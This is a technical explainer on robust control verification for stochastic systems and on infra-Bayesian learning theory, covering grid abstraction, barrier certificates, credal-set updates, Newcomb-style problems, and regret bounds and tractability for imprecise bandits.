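A uniform grid is as fine where the system is obviously safe as where the outcome is in doubt. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) instead starts with a coarse grid and refines it where the specification requires, until the controller is close enough to optimal. *StocHy* (2019) presents a program that also refines its grid step by step, and reports verifying models with up to 12 continuous variables. Mathiesen and colleagues could not compare their method with StocHy because the program crashed in three of its own four case studies. Refinement helps less when the outcome is in doubt over a large region. The decoupled models of Mathiesen and colleagues cannot use it yet because they need a regular grid.

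Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up solving a model that has already been built. The greedy algorithm sorts the next states and then assigns the spare probability down the list, which looks sequential. In *IntervalMDP.jl*, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) use a parallel method for the sorting and compute running totals of the probability left at each place in the list, so that all the assignments can happen at once. On the largest of 35 models, with tens of millions of transitions, 200 steps of value iteration took 30 seconds on a GPU, 372 seconds with the same package on an ordinary processor, and 1,235 seconds in PRISM. This 41-fold gain over PRISM is useful, but adding a variable divided into 100 cells multiplies the total number of cells by 100. Memory also often runs out first, and GPUs tend to have less of it.

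Partial exploration avoids building the whole model. The solver starts from the initial state and visits the states that promising actions are likely to reach. For each unexplored state, it uses the bounds 0 and 1 on the failure probability. Kueffner and colleagues' tool applies robust value iteration locally in this way. The saving can be large if a good controller keeps the system in a small part of the space, but is small if disturbances spread the system over most of the grid. The resulting guarantee applies only to the chosen initial state.

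### Certificates without a grid

A barrier certificate replaces the grid with a single function B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the system has failed. Suppose that from every safe point the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step. After N steps its expected value is at most B(x₀) + cN, where x₀ is the starting point. Since B is at least 1 after a failure,

P(failure within N steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cN

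For the tank, B(x) = x⁴/16 works with c = 0.084. If the tank starts on target, this gives an upper bound of 84% on the probability of failure within ten hours, compared with 24% from the 16-cell grid and a true value of 17.5%. A better function would give a tighter bound, and researchers search for such functions with polynomial optimisation, linear programming and neural networks.

Barrier methods are attractive because a polynomial takes far fewer numbers to describe than a grid. In six variables, a polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients, while a grid with 100 cells per axis has 10¹² cells. However, Mathiesen and colleagues describe barrier methods as more conservative than abstraction, as do Gracia and Lahijanian, who add that they are often limited to bounded horizons. This limit arises because the bound above grows by c at every step until it passes 1.

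### Long horizons

Abstraction errors also build up over time. After the tank has run for a few hours, its true chance of failing in the next hour is about 2.2%, while the worst case in the 16-cell model is 3.1%. An excess of 0.9 percentage points an hour may be tolerable over ten hours, but a much smaller excess can make a guarantee for a safer system useless over more steps. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000 per step and the abstraction adds 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1% over ten steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 64%, while the true probability is only 1%.

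Certifying a 6% limit over 1,000 steps requires the true risk plus the excess to stay below about 0.006% per step. In the tank, the excess shrinks in proportion to cell width. If a six-variable system behaved the same way, a horizon ten times as long would need cells a tenth as wide on every axis, and therefore a million times as many cells.

Dividing the space into cells can also hide progress. Suppose a vehicle moves forward 0.3 metres at every step, and each cell is one metre long. Whether the vehicle leaves its cell on the next step depends on its position within the cell, so the interval for its probability of staying is 0 to 1. In the worst case this interval allows, the vehicle stays in the same cell forever. The vehicle is certain to reach its destination, but its guaranteed probability of doing so is zero unless the cells are at most 0.3 metres long.

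In a parking problem that Mathiesen and colleagues studied, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds first grew with the horizon and then shrank, probably because every run eventually parks, hits the obstacle or leaves the grid. They compared their decoupled interval MDP with SySCoRe, a program that builds an ordinary MDP and accounts for the abstraction error separately. After 100 steps on a grid of 2,500 cells, the gap was 0.02 for the interval MDP and 0.27 for SySCoRe. However, SySCoRe needs far less memory per cell. On this two-variable problem, it reached a gap of 0.006 with 115 megabytes, while the interval MDP needed 938 megabytes for 0.007.

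### Robust reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with neural networks does not need a grid. A network maps the measured state to an action and is trained by trial and error in a simulator. To make the policy robust, designers vary unknown quantities such as mass, friction and wind between runs. They can also train a second network, in the role of nature, to choose the disturbances that most reduce the first one's performance. The computation required depends on the number of simulated runs and the size of the networks, so the method can handle inputs with thousands of variables, such as camera images.

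Adversarial training usually produces a policy without a verified bound on its worst-case performance. Robust value iteration computes the worst-case transition probabilities at every state, whereas a trained adversary searches for damaging ones and may miss the worst. If the adversary makes the policy fail in 3% of runs, the worst-case failure probability is at least about 3%. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on that probability, which the search does not provide. The policy's value estimates do not provide one either, because their errors are unknown in states that training rarely visited.

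Testing the finished policy can give a statistical bound on its failure probability for one setting of the simulator. As with the plant, about 6,600 runs are enough, however many variables there are. Covering 1,000 settings with the same overall precision and confidence takes about 15,300 runs per setting, or 15 million in total. These runs still do not cover the settings in between, unless the engineers know how fast the failure probability can change from one setting to the next. They also do not cover disturbances whose distribution changes during a run.

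A verifier can sometimes abstract the trained policy together with a model of its environment. Fixing the policy removes the search over actions, but the verifier still has to divide the state space into cells and bound the policy network's output over each one. This is feasible for a controller that reads a few sensors. For a policy that acts on camera images, the verifier would also need a model of which images the camera can produce in each state.

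## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses

The methods described so far need a model that covers the whole environment, as a list of states or a grid of cells. A learning agent in the open world has no such model, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for this situation. Each of its hypotheses is a set of distributions that describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest unspecified.

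### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over a class of hypotheses, each of which completely describes an environment. Guarantees about the agent assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses and has positive prior probability. If this holds, the agent's predictions converge to the truth for the policy it follows, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under other policies. Kosoy said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism deals with non-realizability, where this assumption fails.

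Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can then go wrong. An agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long block, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just seen, then sees only the other outcome throughout the next block. More data never fixes this. If heads and tails alternated, the agent would settle on 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation its hypotheses allow.

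Adding more hypotheses does not solve the problem, because an agent cannot evaluate a hypothesis that requires more computation than the agent has. An exact hypothesis about a world that contains the agent would have to include an exact model of the agent.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify the true hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose that under one hypothesis, each network's label is the size of its largest group of points that are all linked to one another, and under a rival hypothesis, it is the size of its largest group with no links. Both sizes are hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell the hypotheses apart by asking for the label of a network of 100 points that are all linked, which is 100 under the first and 1 under the second. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write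 down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That seems right for an agent in the open world, but such a class may well contain an exact description of a small simulated plant.

### Omega's two questions

Gelb uses a thought experiment to argue against relying on a single distribution. Bob, a Bayesian, plays against Omega, who is good at predicting both Bob and the answers to two yes-no questions. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Omega picks one question to ask, and Bob can bet on yes or no, or decline to bet. If he bets, he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

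Bob has one joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet does not affect the answers. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on the likelier answer therefore has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so Bob bets. But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question, and asks one that he would get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4. His true expected profit per round is

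1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, though the term usually means a certain loss and Bob loses only on average. Over many rounds, however, a loss is almost certain. Bob could avoid it by supposing that his bets change the answers, which would be an odd theory of the world, or by accurately modeling how Omega's choice depends on his betting policy. The example is therefore a problem for Bayesians who lack such a model, for instance because Omega is too complex for them to simulate.

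Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all joint distributions that give the answers the right probabilities. For any plan that includes a bet, the set contains a distribution under which Omega's choice of question makes the plan lose on average. Declining is worth zero, so Ingrid declines. She would also decline if a coin toss chose the questions, and would miss an expected profit of five cents a round.

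### Hypotheses about part of the world

Suppose an agent observes an endless sequence of bits. It suspects that the even-numbered bits come from a fair coin, and has no idea where the odd-numbered ones come from. A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. A credal set can instead contain every distribution in which each even bit is 1 with probability 1/2, regardless of the earlier bits. A ticket that pays $1 if a particular even bit is 1 then has a lower expectation of $0.50, while the same ticket on an odd bit has a lower expectation of zero.

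This hypothesis can be true even if the odd bits come from a program the agent could never run. The agent still has to assume that the true distribution lies inside one of its sets, but this is a weaker assumption than realizability, which requires one of its hypotheses to match the truth exactly.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over many such sets. It takes the worst case within each set and then averages the results using the prior's weights. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a classical mixture. In a Knightian mixture, the agent has no weights and takes the worst case over all the sets together.

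The weights keep unlikely disasters from dominating every decision. Suppose an agent gives 95% weight to the hypothesis that two slot machines pay $1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case for both machines is zero, so their scores are 0.57 and 0.38, and the agent plays the first machine. A hypothesis under which no action makes any difference cannot affect the choice. In a Knightian mixture of the two hypotheses, both machines would score zero.

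Aryal and colleagues measured how much worse an agent can do without the weights. They built a game with two arms, one of which gives a reward more often. In safe worlds that arm is harmless, but in risky worlds it occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent had no weights for safe and risky worlds. The table gives each agent's median shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

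| Agent | 99% of worlds risky | 99% of worlds safe |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the correct prior is 1% risky, so the two Bayesian agents are the same. Worst-case choice protected the agent against a badly wrong prior, but it hurt performance considerably when danger was rare.

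### Crisp causal laws

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis also has to cover the results of different policies. An environment μ takes the history so far and the agent's latest action, and gives a distribution over the next observation. Combined with a policy π, it gives a distribution over whole histories. Gelb's series of essays, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses crisp causal laws as hypotheses. Given a set of environments, the crisp causal law Λ maps each policy π to

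Λ(π) = the smallest credal set containing the history distribution of π in every environment in the set

"Crisp" means that a distribution is either in the set or not, with no degrees of membership.

The plant with independent intervals is an example. Each allowed transition function is an environment. The law maps the policy of stopping in Degraded to a set of distributions with failure probabilities of up to 6.20%, and the policy of repairing to a set where they reach 7.25%. The agent chooses by the minimax rule, which is maxmin choice stated for a loss L instead of a reward:

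min over π of max over p in Λ(π) of E_p[L]

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the agent stops.

Different sets of environments can give the same law. Suppose an agent takes action 0 or 1 once and sees outcome 0 or 1. In one environment the outcome is always 0, and in another it is always 1. Adding a third environment, where the outcome copies the action, doesn't change the law, because for either action the outcome is the same as in one of the other two. The law therefore doesn't record whether the set includes the third environment, a difference that could never matter.

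This is true only for policies that do not randomise. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its action would produce a new distribution in the copying environment, one where action and outcome always match. Infra-Bayesianism therefore usually treats the coin as part of the environment. The agent chooses to use the coin as its action and then observes the result. This also allows for coins that are biased or that an opponent can read.

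### Infradistributions

Crisp causal laws are enough for choosing a policy at the start, but updating every member of a credal set can make an agent abandon its plan, as in the example of the fair coin X and the coin Y of unknown bias. Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching a scale and a constant to each distribution. Aryal and colleagues write the result as a pair (λμ, b), called an affine measure, where μ is a probability distribution and λ and b are numbers that are at least zero. Its value for a reward f is

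λ E_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and its lower expectation is the lowest value that any pair gives. A credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0. The full theory also requires, among other conditions, that a constant reward of 0 has lower expectation 0 and a constant reward of 1 has lower expectation 1.

When the agent observes an event, it updates each pair as follows:

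1. Remove from λμ all histories that the observation rules out, without scaling the rest back up.
2. Add to b the expected reward, weighted by λ, that the agent's plan would have earned in the removed histories.
3. Shift and rescale all the pairs together so that the constants 0 and 1 have the right lower expectations again.

The third step does not affect how the agent ranks its options.

In that two-coin example, the agent planned to pay $40 for the $100 ticket on X landing heads, whether or not the coins matched. Suppose it starts with $40. It then ends with $100 or $0 if it buys the ticket and $40 if it doesn't. Now it learns that the coins match.

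Let q be the probability that Y lands heads. The pair for q keeps a measure of q/2 on heads for X and (1 − q)/2 on tails. If the coins had differed, the agent would also have bought the ticket, and X would have been heads in that branch with probability (1 − q)/2. The constant is therefore b = 100 × (1 − q)/2 = 50(1 − q). In dollars, the agent's options are worth

Buy: 100 × q/2 + 50(1 − q) = 50

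Refuse: 40 × 1/2 + 50(1 − q) = 70 − 50q

Buying is worth $50 for every q, but refusing is worth only $20 if q is 1, so the agent buys as planned. If the agent had conditioned each distribution instead, the worst case would have been $0 for buying and $40 for refusing. Rescaling doubles the infra-Bayesian values to $100 and $40. These values rank the options but are not estimates of what the agent will earn.

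Before the report, buying in both cases and buying only if the coins differ also have lower expectations of $50 and $20, respectively. The values match because, for every distribution in the set, the remaining measure gives the expected reward from the branch that happened, and the constant gives the expected reward from the branch that did not. Their sum is the expected reward of the whole plan, so the plan that was best at the start is still best after the report.

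The update also accounts for how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Suppose the evidence had probability 0.5 under distribution A and 0.01 under B, and that under both, the agent's plan would have earned an average of 0.6 if the evidence had been different. Each constant is the probability of different evidence multiplied by this average, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for B.

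| Option | Expected reward under A | Expected reward under B | Worst case after conditioning | Worst case after infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

An agent that updates by conditioning treats A and B alike and chooses left. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses right, because the evidence was so improbable under B that the choice hardly affects B's total. B remains in the set, whereas the threshold rules discussed earlier would remove it permanently.

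If the set contains only one distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses as a Bayesian would. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simple games, and their program made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

The disadvantage is that the updated set depends on the agent's plans and goals as well as the evidence. If the agent had planned to refuse the ticket when the coins differed, the constant would be $20 for every q. After hearing that the coins match, refusing would then be worth $40, and buying would be worth $20 at worst. Walley's updated bounds, by contrast, depend only on the initial set and the evidence.

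One can also question why the agent should count money from a branch it knows did not happen. The usual defence is that learning guarantees measure a policy's performance under the prior, so the agent should keep following the policy that was best under the prior. This is a good reason to use the update when designing an agent, but it doesn't make the updated set a summary of what the evidence supports.

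### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana construction

Some environments respond to an agent's policy, not only to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box contains $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is always right, taking one box earns $10 and taking both earns $1.

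The environments in a crisp causal law respond only to actions. Suppose the predictor is represented by two environments, one where it predicted one box and one where it predicted two. In the worst case, the opaque box is empty whatever the agent does, so taking one box is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1. The set includes worlds where the prediction is wrong, which the problem rules out.

Kosoy and Appel exclude these worlds by giving the agent an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, whenever its action contradicts the prediction.

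| Action | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | Nirvana | $10 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The agent judges each policy by its worst-case environment, which is never one that leads to Nirvana. In that environment the prediction always matches the policy, so the agent takes one box.

One can object that this is a trick, since the agent's reward now includes a prize unrelated to its goals. It also works only if the agent plans for the worst case, because an agent that planned for the best case would expect to reach Nirvana. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses a less artificial version, in which the probabilities in a distribution can add up to less than one. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss, so nature gains nothing by choosing it. This removes the infinite reward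 but still treats a contradiction as the best outcome for the agent.

Assigning infinite reward also fails for randomised policies. An agent that takes one box with probability 0.9 has some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward is infinite in both environments. This is another reason to treat random devices as part of the environment.

A more serious limitation concerns predictions about situations that never arise. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $10 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when the agent sees that it is full. An agent that would take only the full box should get $10. But nature can choose the environment where the predictor expected it to take both. The second box is then empty, the agent takes the $1, and nothing contradicts the prediction because the agent never sees a full box. The policy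 therefore guarantees only $1, no more than always taking both boxes. If a box that should be empty were sometimes full by mistake, the agent could contradict the wrong prediction, and the infinite reward would again exclude that environment.

The series of essays therefore proves its result on such problems only under a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that its policy never leads to.

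Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, varying the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose the better policy on both sides of this threshold. However, it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its model took the policy as an input. The experiment therefore did not need the Nirvana construction, and any method that compared whole policies using the same information would have made the same choices.

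### What is new and what is renamed

Much of the framework is imprecise probability under different names, as the table shows.

| Infra-Bayesian term | Established term |
|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set |
| Expectation under a crisp infradistribution | Lower expectation, or Walley's lower prevision |
| Murphy | Nature |
| Crisp supra-MDP | Robust MDP with a credal set for each state and action |

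*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes an algorithm for finite horizons, memoryless optimal policies for discounted losses, and a connection to stochastic games. All three have close counterparts in the literature on robust MDPs. The paper shows how to merge states while keeping a guarantee for the full model, which is also the purpose of interval abstractions.

The mathematics wiki nLab, in its entry *infra-Bayesianism*, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets. An infradistribution can break Walley's third coherence condition, which makes prices proportional to stakes, because doubling the reward f doubles λE_μ[f] but leaves the constant b unchanged. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* had already relaxed this condition. Kosoy and Appel added a use for b, as a record of the branches that did not happen.

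Infra-Bayesianism differs from robust MDPs mainly by adding this update, priors over partial hypotheses, and environments that respond to the agent's policy. In a robust MDP, the modeller normally chooses one uncertainty set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can have many and learn which of them describe its environment.

Computation has advanced much less than the theory. Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof of concept for problems without states, where each round is a fresh choice between a few actions. It stores only the corners of each infradistribution, which works because the update never creates new corners. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions over several steps, continuous states and large classes of hypotheses to future work, so their program could not yet handle even the four-state plant.

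## What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

### Regret and learnability

An infra-Bayesian agent starts with many set-valued hypotheses and has to find out from experience which of them fit its environment. Regret measures what this learning costs. Suppose the agent acts for T rounds, and let V be the average reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Its regret is

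T × V − (expected total reward)

where nature may choose any distributions that the true hypothesis allows.

For example, suppose slot machine A pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and machine B pays $1 with probability 0.5. An agent that knew this could guarantee an average of 50 cents a round by playing B, so V is 0.5. If an agent plays A for 100 rounds and A pays 30% of the time, its regret is $20. If A would have paid 80% of the time, an agent that plays B still has zero regret, although it misses an average of 30 cents a round. Standard bandit theory would count those 30 cents as regret, because it compares the agent with the best machine in the actual environment.

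A class of hypotheses is learnable if an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can choose policies in a way that makes its regret per round tend to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the number of rounds T grows.

Some classes are not learnable because a single mistake can be permanent. Suppose a controller must open either the left or the right valve on its first day. In one world, the left valve destroys the plant, while the right valve keeps it earning $1 a day. In the other world, the valves are swapped. If the controller opens the left valve with probability p, its regret per day is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, however long the time horizon T is.

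Using sets does not solve this problem, because an exactly specified world is a set with one member. Merging the two worlds into a single hypothesis would make the class learnable, but only because that hypothesis would guarantee nothing. Whichever valve the controller chose, the worst case would destroy the plant, so V would be 0 and every choice would have zero regret.

Learning theorists usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In a model with finitely many states, this holds if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the hypothesis. The assumption is a poor fit for safety because the worst failures of a real plant are irreversible. An agent that faces such failures needs a safe policy before it starts learning.

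### Imprecise bandits

A bandit problem has no states, so no choice can trap the agent. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a version with credal sets, which later papers call robust bandits. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent picks an option, or "arm".
2. Nature picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. Its choice may depend on the whole history.
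3. The agent sees an outcome, and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema, and both cross a third road. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they divide those trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. If the lights make beach drivers wait 5 seconds on average and cinema drivers 15, the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema and the average wait is 15 seconds. If both groups wait 10 seconds, the average is always 10. The agent has to learn the total number of leisure trips and the traffic on the third road, but it doesn't have to predict how residents will divide their trips.

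Standard bandit models do not fit this city. Stochastic bandits assume that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of rewards. Adversarial linear bandits let the rewards change over time but require them to depend linearly on the setting, whereas drivers may switch roads abruptly when a red light becomes slightly too long.

The hypotheses need some structure because there are infinitely many possible settings. Kosoy requires linear equations on the average outcome, such as "leisure trips total 6,000 a day", with a finite number of unknown parameters. Inequalities, such as "this arm pays at least 30 cents on average" or the plant's probability ranges, do not fit directly, and Kosoy reports that hypotheses of this kind often have poor regret bounds.

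When the list of arms is short, no such structure is needed. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that an existing algorithm, Exp3, is enough. Exp3 earns almost as much as the best single arm would have earned, and the arm with the best guarantee earns at least V per round on average.

### Learning by optimism

Kosoy's algorithm for the structured case, imprecise UCB (upper confidence bound), works as follows:

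1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Find the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value, and play its best arm.
3. Keep playing that arm until the average outcome is far enough from some remaining hypotheses to narrow the set substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that conflict with the average, allowing for sampling error, and return to step 2.

Suppose the remaining hypotheses put the number of leisure trips between 4,000 and 8,000 a day. The agent acts as if it were 4,000, because fewer trips mean less waiting. If the daily average turns out to be 4,000, the total wait is no worse than the agent expected. If it is 7,000, the agent removes the hypotheses near 4,000 and chooses again. As long as the true hypothesis remains in the set, the optimistic value is at least V, so the agent either does about as well as V or rules out some hypotheses.

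Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T, the regret is at most of order

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T

where D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations. The number of arms does not appear. Since the regret grows as √T, four times as many rounds halve the regret per round. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so even before the other factors, the bound allows the equivalent of 1,000 rounds with the largest possible loss.

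### The geometry behind the bound

S measures how sharp the angle is between the set defined by a hypothesis's equations and the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis says that the average outcome is on a horizontal line at height h. If the reward is the horizontal position, the worst case is where the line meets the left edge of the disc, and the reward there is −√(1 − h²). S is the sine of the angle between the line and the edge at that point, which is √(1 − h²).

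When h is 0, S is 1, and a small error in h hardly changes the worst case. When h is 0.995, S is only 0.1. If the true height is 0.99, the worst case is −0.14 instead of −0.10, so an error of 0.005 in the height causes an error about eight times as large in the value. The agent therefore needs more data to learn V.

R is the size of the largest hypothesis, measured by a norm based on how strongly its equations respond to changes in the outcome. Multiplying one hypothesis's equations by a constant does not change its predictions but can change R, so the best bound comes from the scaling with the smallest R. R and S are both manageable in some natural problems. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses monthly doses for a patient with three symptoms. The probabilities of two symptoms depend on the dose and on unknown traits of the patient, while the third is unpredictable. Here R is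 at most 12 and S is 1.

Regret can grow much more slowly if there is a gap between good and bad choices. In an ordinary bandit, the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the second-best arm. For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1 and a gap of 0.2, the standard bounds that Kosoy quotes compare as follows.

| Rounds | Bound without using the gap | Bound using the gap |
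|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42,000 | 2,200 |
| 100 million | 486,000 | 2,950 |

For credal sets, the gap concerns false hypotheses that could mislead an optimistic agent. Under such a hypothesis, the best guaranteed value is at least as high as under the true one, but the arm that appears best has a lower true guaranteed value than the arm that is actually best. The gap is g if, in every such case, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for the misleading arm are at least g apart. If g is positive, playing that arm soon reveals that the hypothesis is false, and regret grows only as a power of log T. The gap can be positive in repeated games with finitely many moves. It may be zero if the arms form a continuous range, as it is for ordinary linear bandits whose set of arms has a smooth boundary.

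### From bandits to environments with states

Appel and Kosoy extended this theory in *Regret bounds for robust online decision making* (2025). Their framework covers robust linear bandits and tabular reinforcement learning, where the environment has a finite list of states and actions. It builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how hard a learning problem is. For ordinary hypotheses, the coefficient is

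min over p of max over M of E[regret under M − γ × (distance from M to M₀)²]

Here M₀ is the agent's current estimate, M is a possible true model, and p is a distribution the agent draws its decision from. The distance is between the outcomes M and M₀ predict for that decision, and γ sets how much regret the agent will accept for information. If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose decisions that cause high regret only when they also reveal that the estimate is wrong.

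With set-valued hypotheses, regret now means a shortfall from the guaranteed value, and information means evidence that outcomes fall outside a set. For example, a machine that pays out 60% of the time provides evidence against "exactly 50%" but not against "between 30% and 80%".

Kosoy cites an earlier algorithm for repeated games with states. Its regret grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of times the agent plays the game. For a million games, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. But the algorithm covers problems that imprecise UCB cannot, because in a bandit the agent's actions don't affect its later options.

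### Which learners run in polynomial time

A small regret bound is of little use if the agent cannot compute its next action. Imprecise UCB must search all the remaining hypotheses for the most optimistic one, and Kosoy gave no bound on how long this takes. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations.

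Their learner keeps a record of the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen. The record defines a penalty p(x, y), which is small if the combination of arm x and outcome y resembles earlier ones and large if it does not. The learner gives each arm the score

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)]

where r is the reward. This is a worst case in which unfamiliar outcomes count as less threatening than they might be, so it is an optimistic score. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome after every round. When n rounds with that arm give an average for which n × p reaches 1, it updates the record and chooses again.

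A block of rounds therefore ends early only when the average is surprising. Each update at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that stores the record, so the number of blocks grows as log T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each block adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ. Setting λ to √T balances the two. With a million rounds, each block adds about 1,000, and all the rounds together add about another 1,000.

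To choose an arm, the learner must maximise a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn this into a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. A 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired precision in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak's first learner had regret of order T^(2/3), and they report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T. They also had AI models draft the appendix proofs, then revised the drafts over several rounds. The paper is very recent, so outside experts have had little time to check it.

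Small changes make the problem NP-hard. Replacing the ball of outcomes with the set of probability distributions over a finite list, such as a plant's possible next states, is enough, and so is replacing the ball of arms with a cube. In the proof for the cube, each coordinate of an arm represents a point in a network, and the best arm divides the points into two groups with as many links between them as possible. Finding that division is a standard NP-hard problem. A cube with 50 dimensions has only 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners, any of which might be the best arm.

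In both cases, finding the best arm is already hard when the hypothesis is known. A fast learner would solve that problem too, because one could run it on simulated outcomes and see which arms it chose. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy for a known hypothesis but learning is still hard.

| Problem | Regret, up to logarithmic factors | Computation |
|---|---|---|
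| k arms, any credal sets | √(kT) | Polynomial time |
| Balls of arms and outcomes, linear equations | √T | Polynomial time |
| Kosoy's wider linear class | √T, or logarithmic with a gap | NP-hard in some cases |
| Finite list of states and actions | Bounds from Appel and Kosoy | Not addressed |

### Is low regret enough?

An agent with low regret can still behave foolishly when outcomes are better than its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose a power cut costs a plant $10 on any day it happens, and the plant's controller can run a valve test that costs $1 and never helps. The controller's only hypothesis is that power cuts may happen on any day and the test has no effect on them, so the best it can guarantee is a loss of at most $10 a day.

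Suppose a controller runs the test every day as long as power cuts come exactly every second day, starting with a day without one. If the pattern ever breaks, it never tests again. If the pattern continues forever, the controller loses $6 a day instead of $5, but its regret is negative because it does $4 a day better than the guarantee. In the worst case there is a cut every day, so the pattern breaks at once and the controller wastes only $1 in total. The controller therefore has very low regret, although it may repeat a harmful test forever.

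More informative hypotheses can rule this out, because the regret bound applies to every true hypothesis in the class. If the class also includes "no cuts on odd-numbered days" and that hypothesis is true, the guaranteed loss is $5 a day, so the pointless tests cause a regret of $1 a day. If the class includes the hypothesis that slot machine A pays between 70% and 90% of the time, and that hypothesis is true, the agent must eventually earn almost 70 cents a round.

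The hypothesis does not have to describe the pattern completely. Suppose cuts happen on every day whose number is not divisible by a square larger than 1, which is about 61% of days. A hypothesis that only excludes cuts on days divisible by 4 or 9 guarantees a loss of at most $6.67 a day. A controller that tests every day during this pattern loses about $7.08 a day, so an agent with low regret cannot behave this way. It is still unknown whether a class small enough to learn can come this close to every pattern the agent might meet.

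Adding a hypothesis that the cuts cost at most $5 a day on average would require specifying the period to average over. If the period is 100 days, ever longer runs of good and bad days will eventually violate the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on the length of that life, T, and allowing such hypotheses can make a class impossible to learn. For example, to check a hypothesis that tests bring a benefit only after the agent has run them for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life testing.

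Supporters of the theory reply that a regret bound permits pointless tests but does not cause them. An algorithm like imprecise UCB would run the test only if it were the best action under a hypothesis that still seemed plausible. Any agent with a wide range of hypotheses may also have to try harmful actions occasionally, since they might have benefits it has not yet discovered. For instance, valve tests might prevent power cuts.

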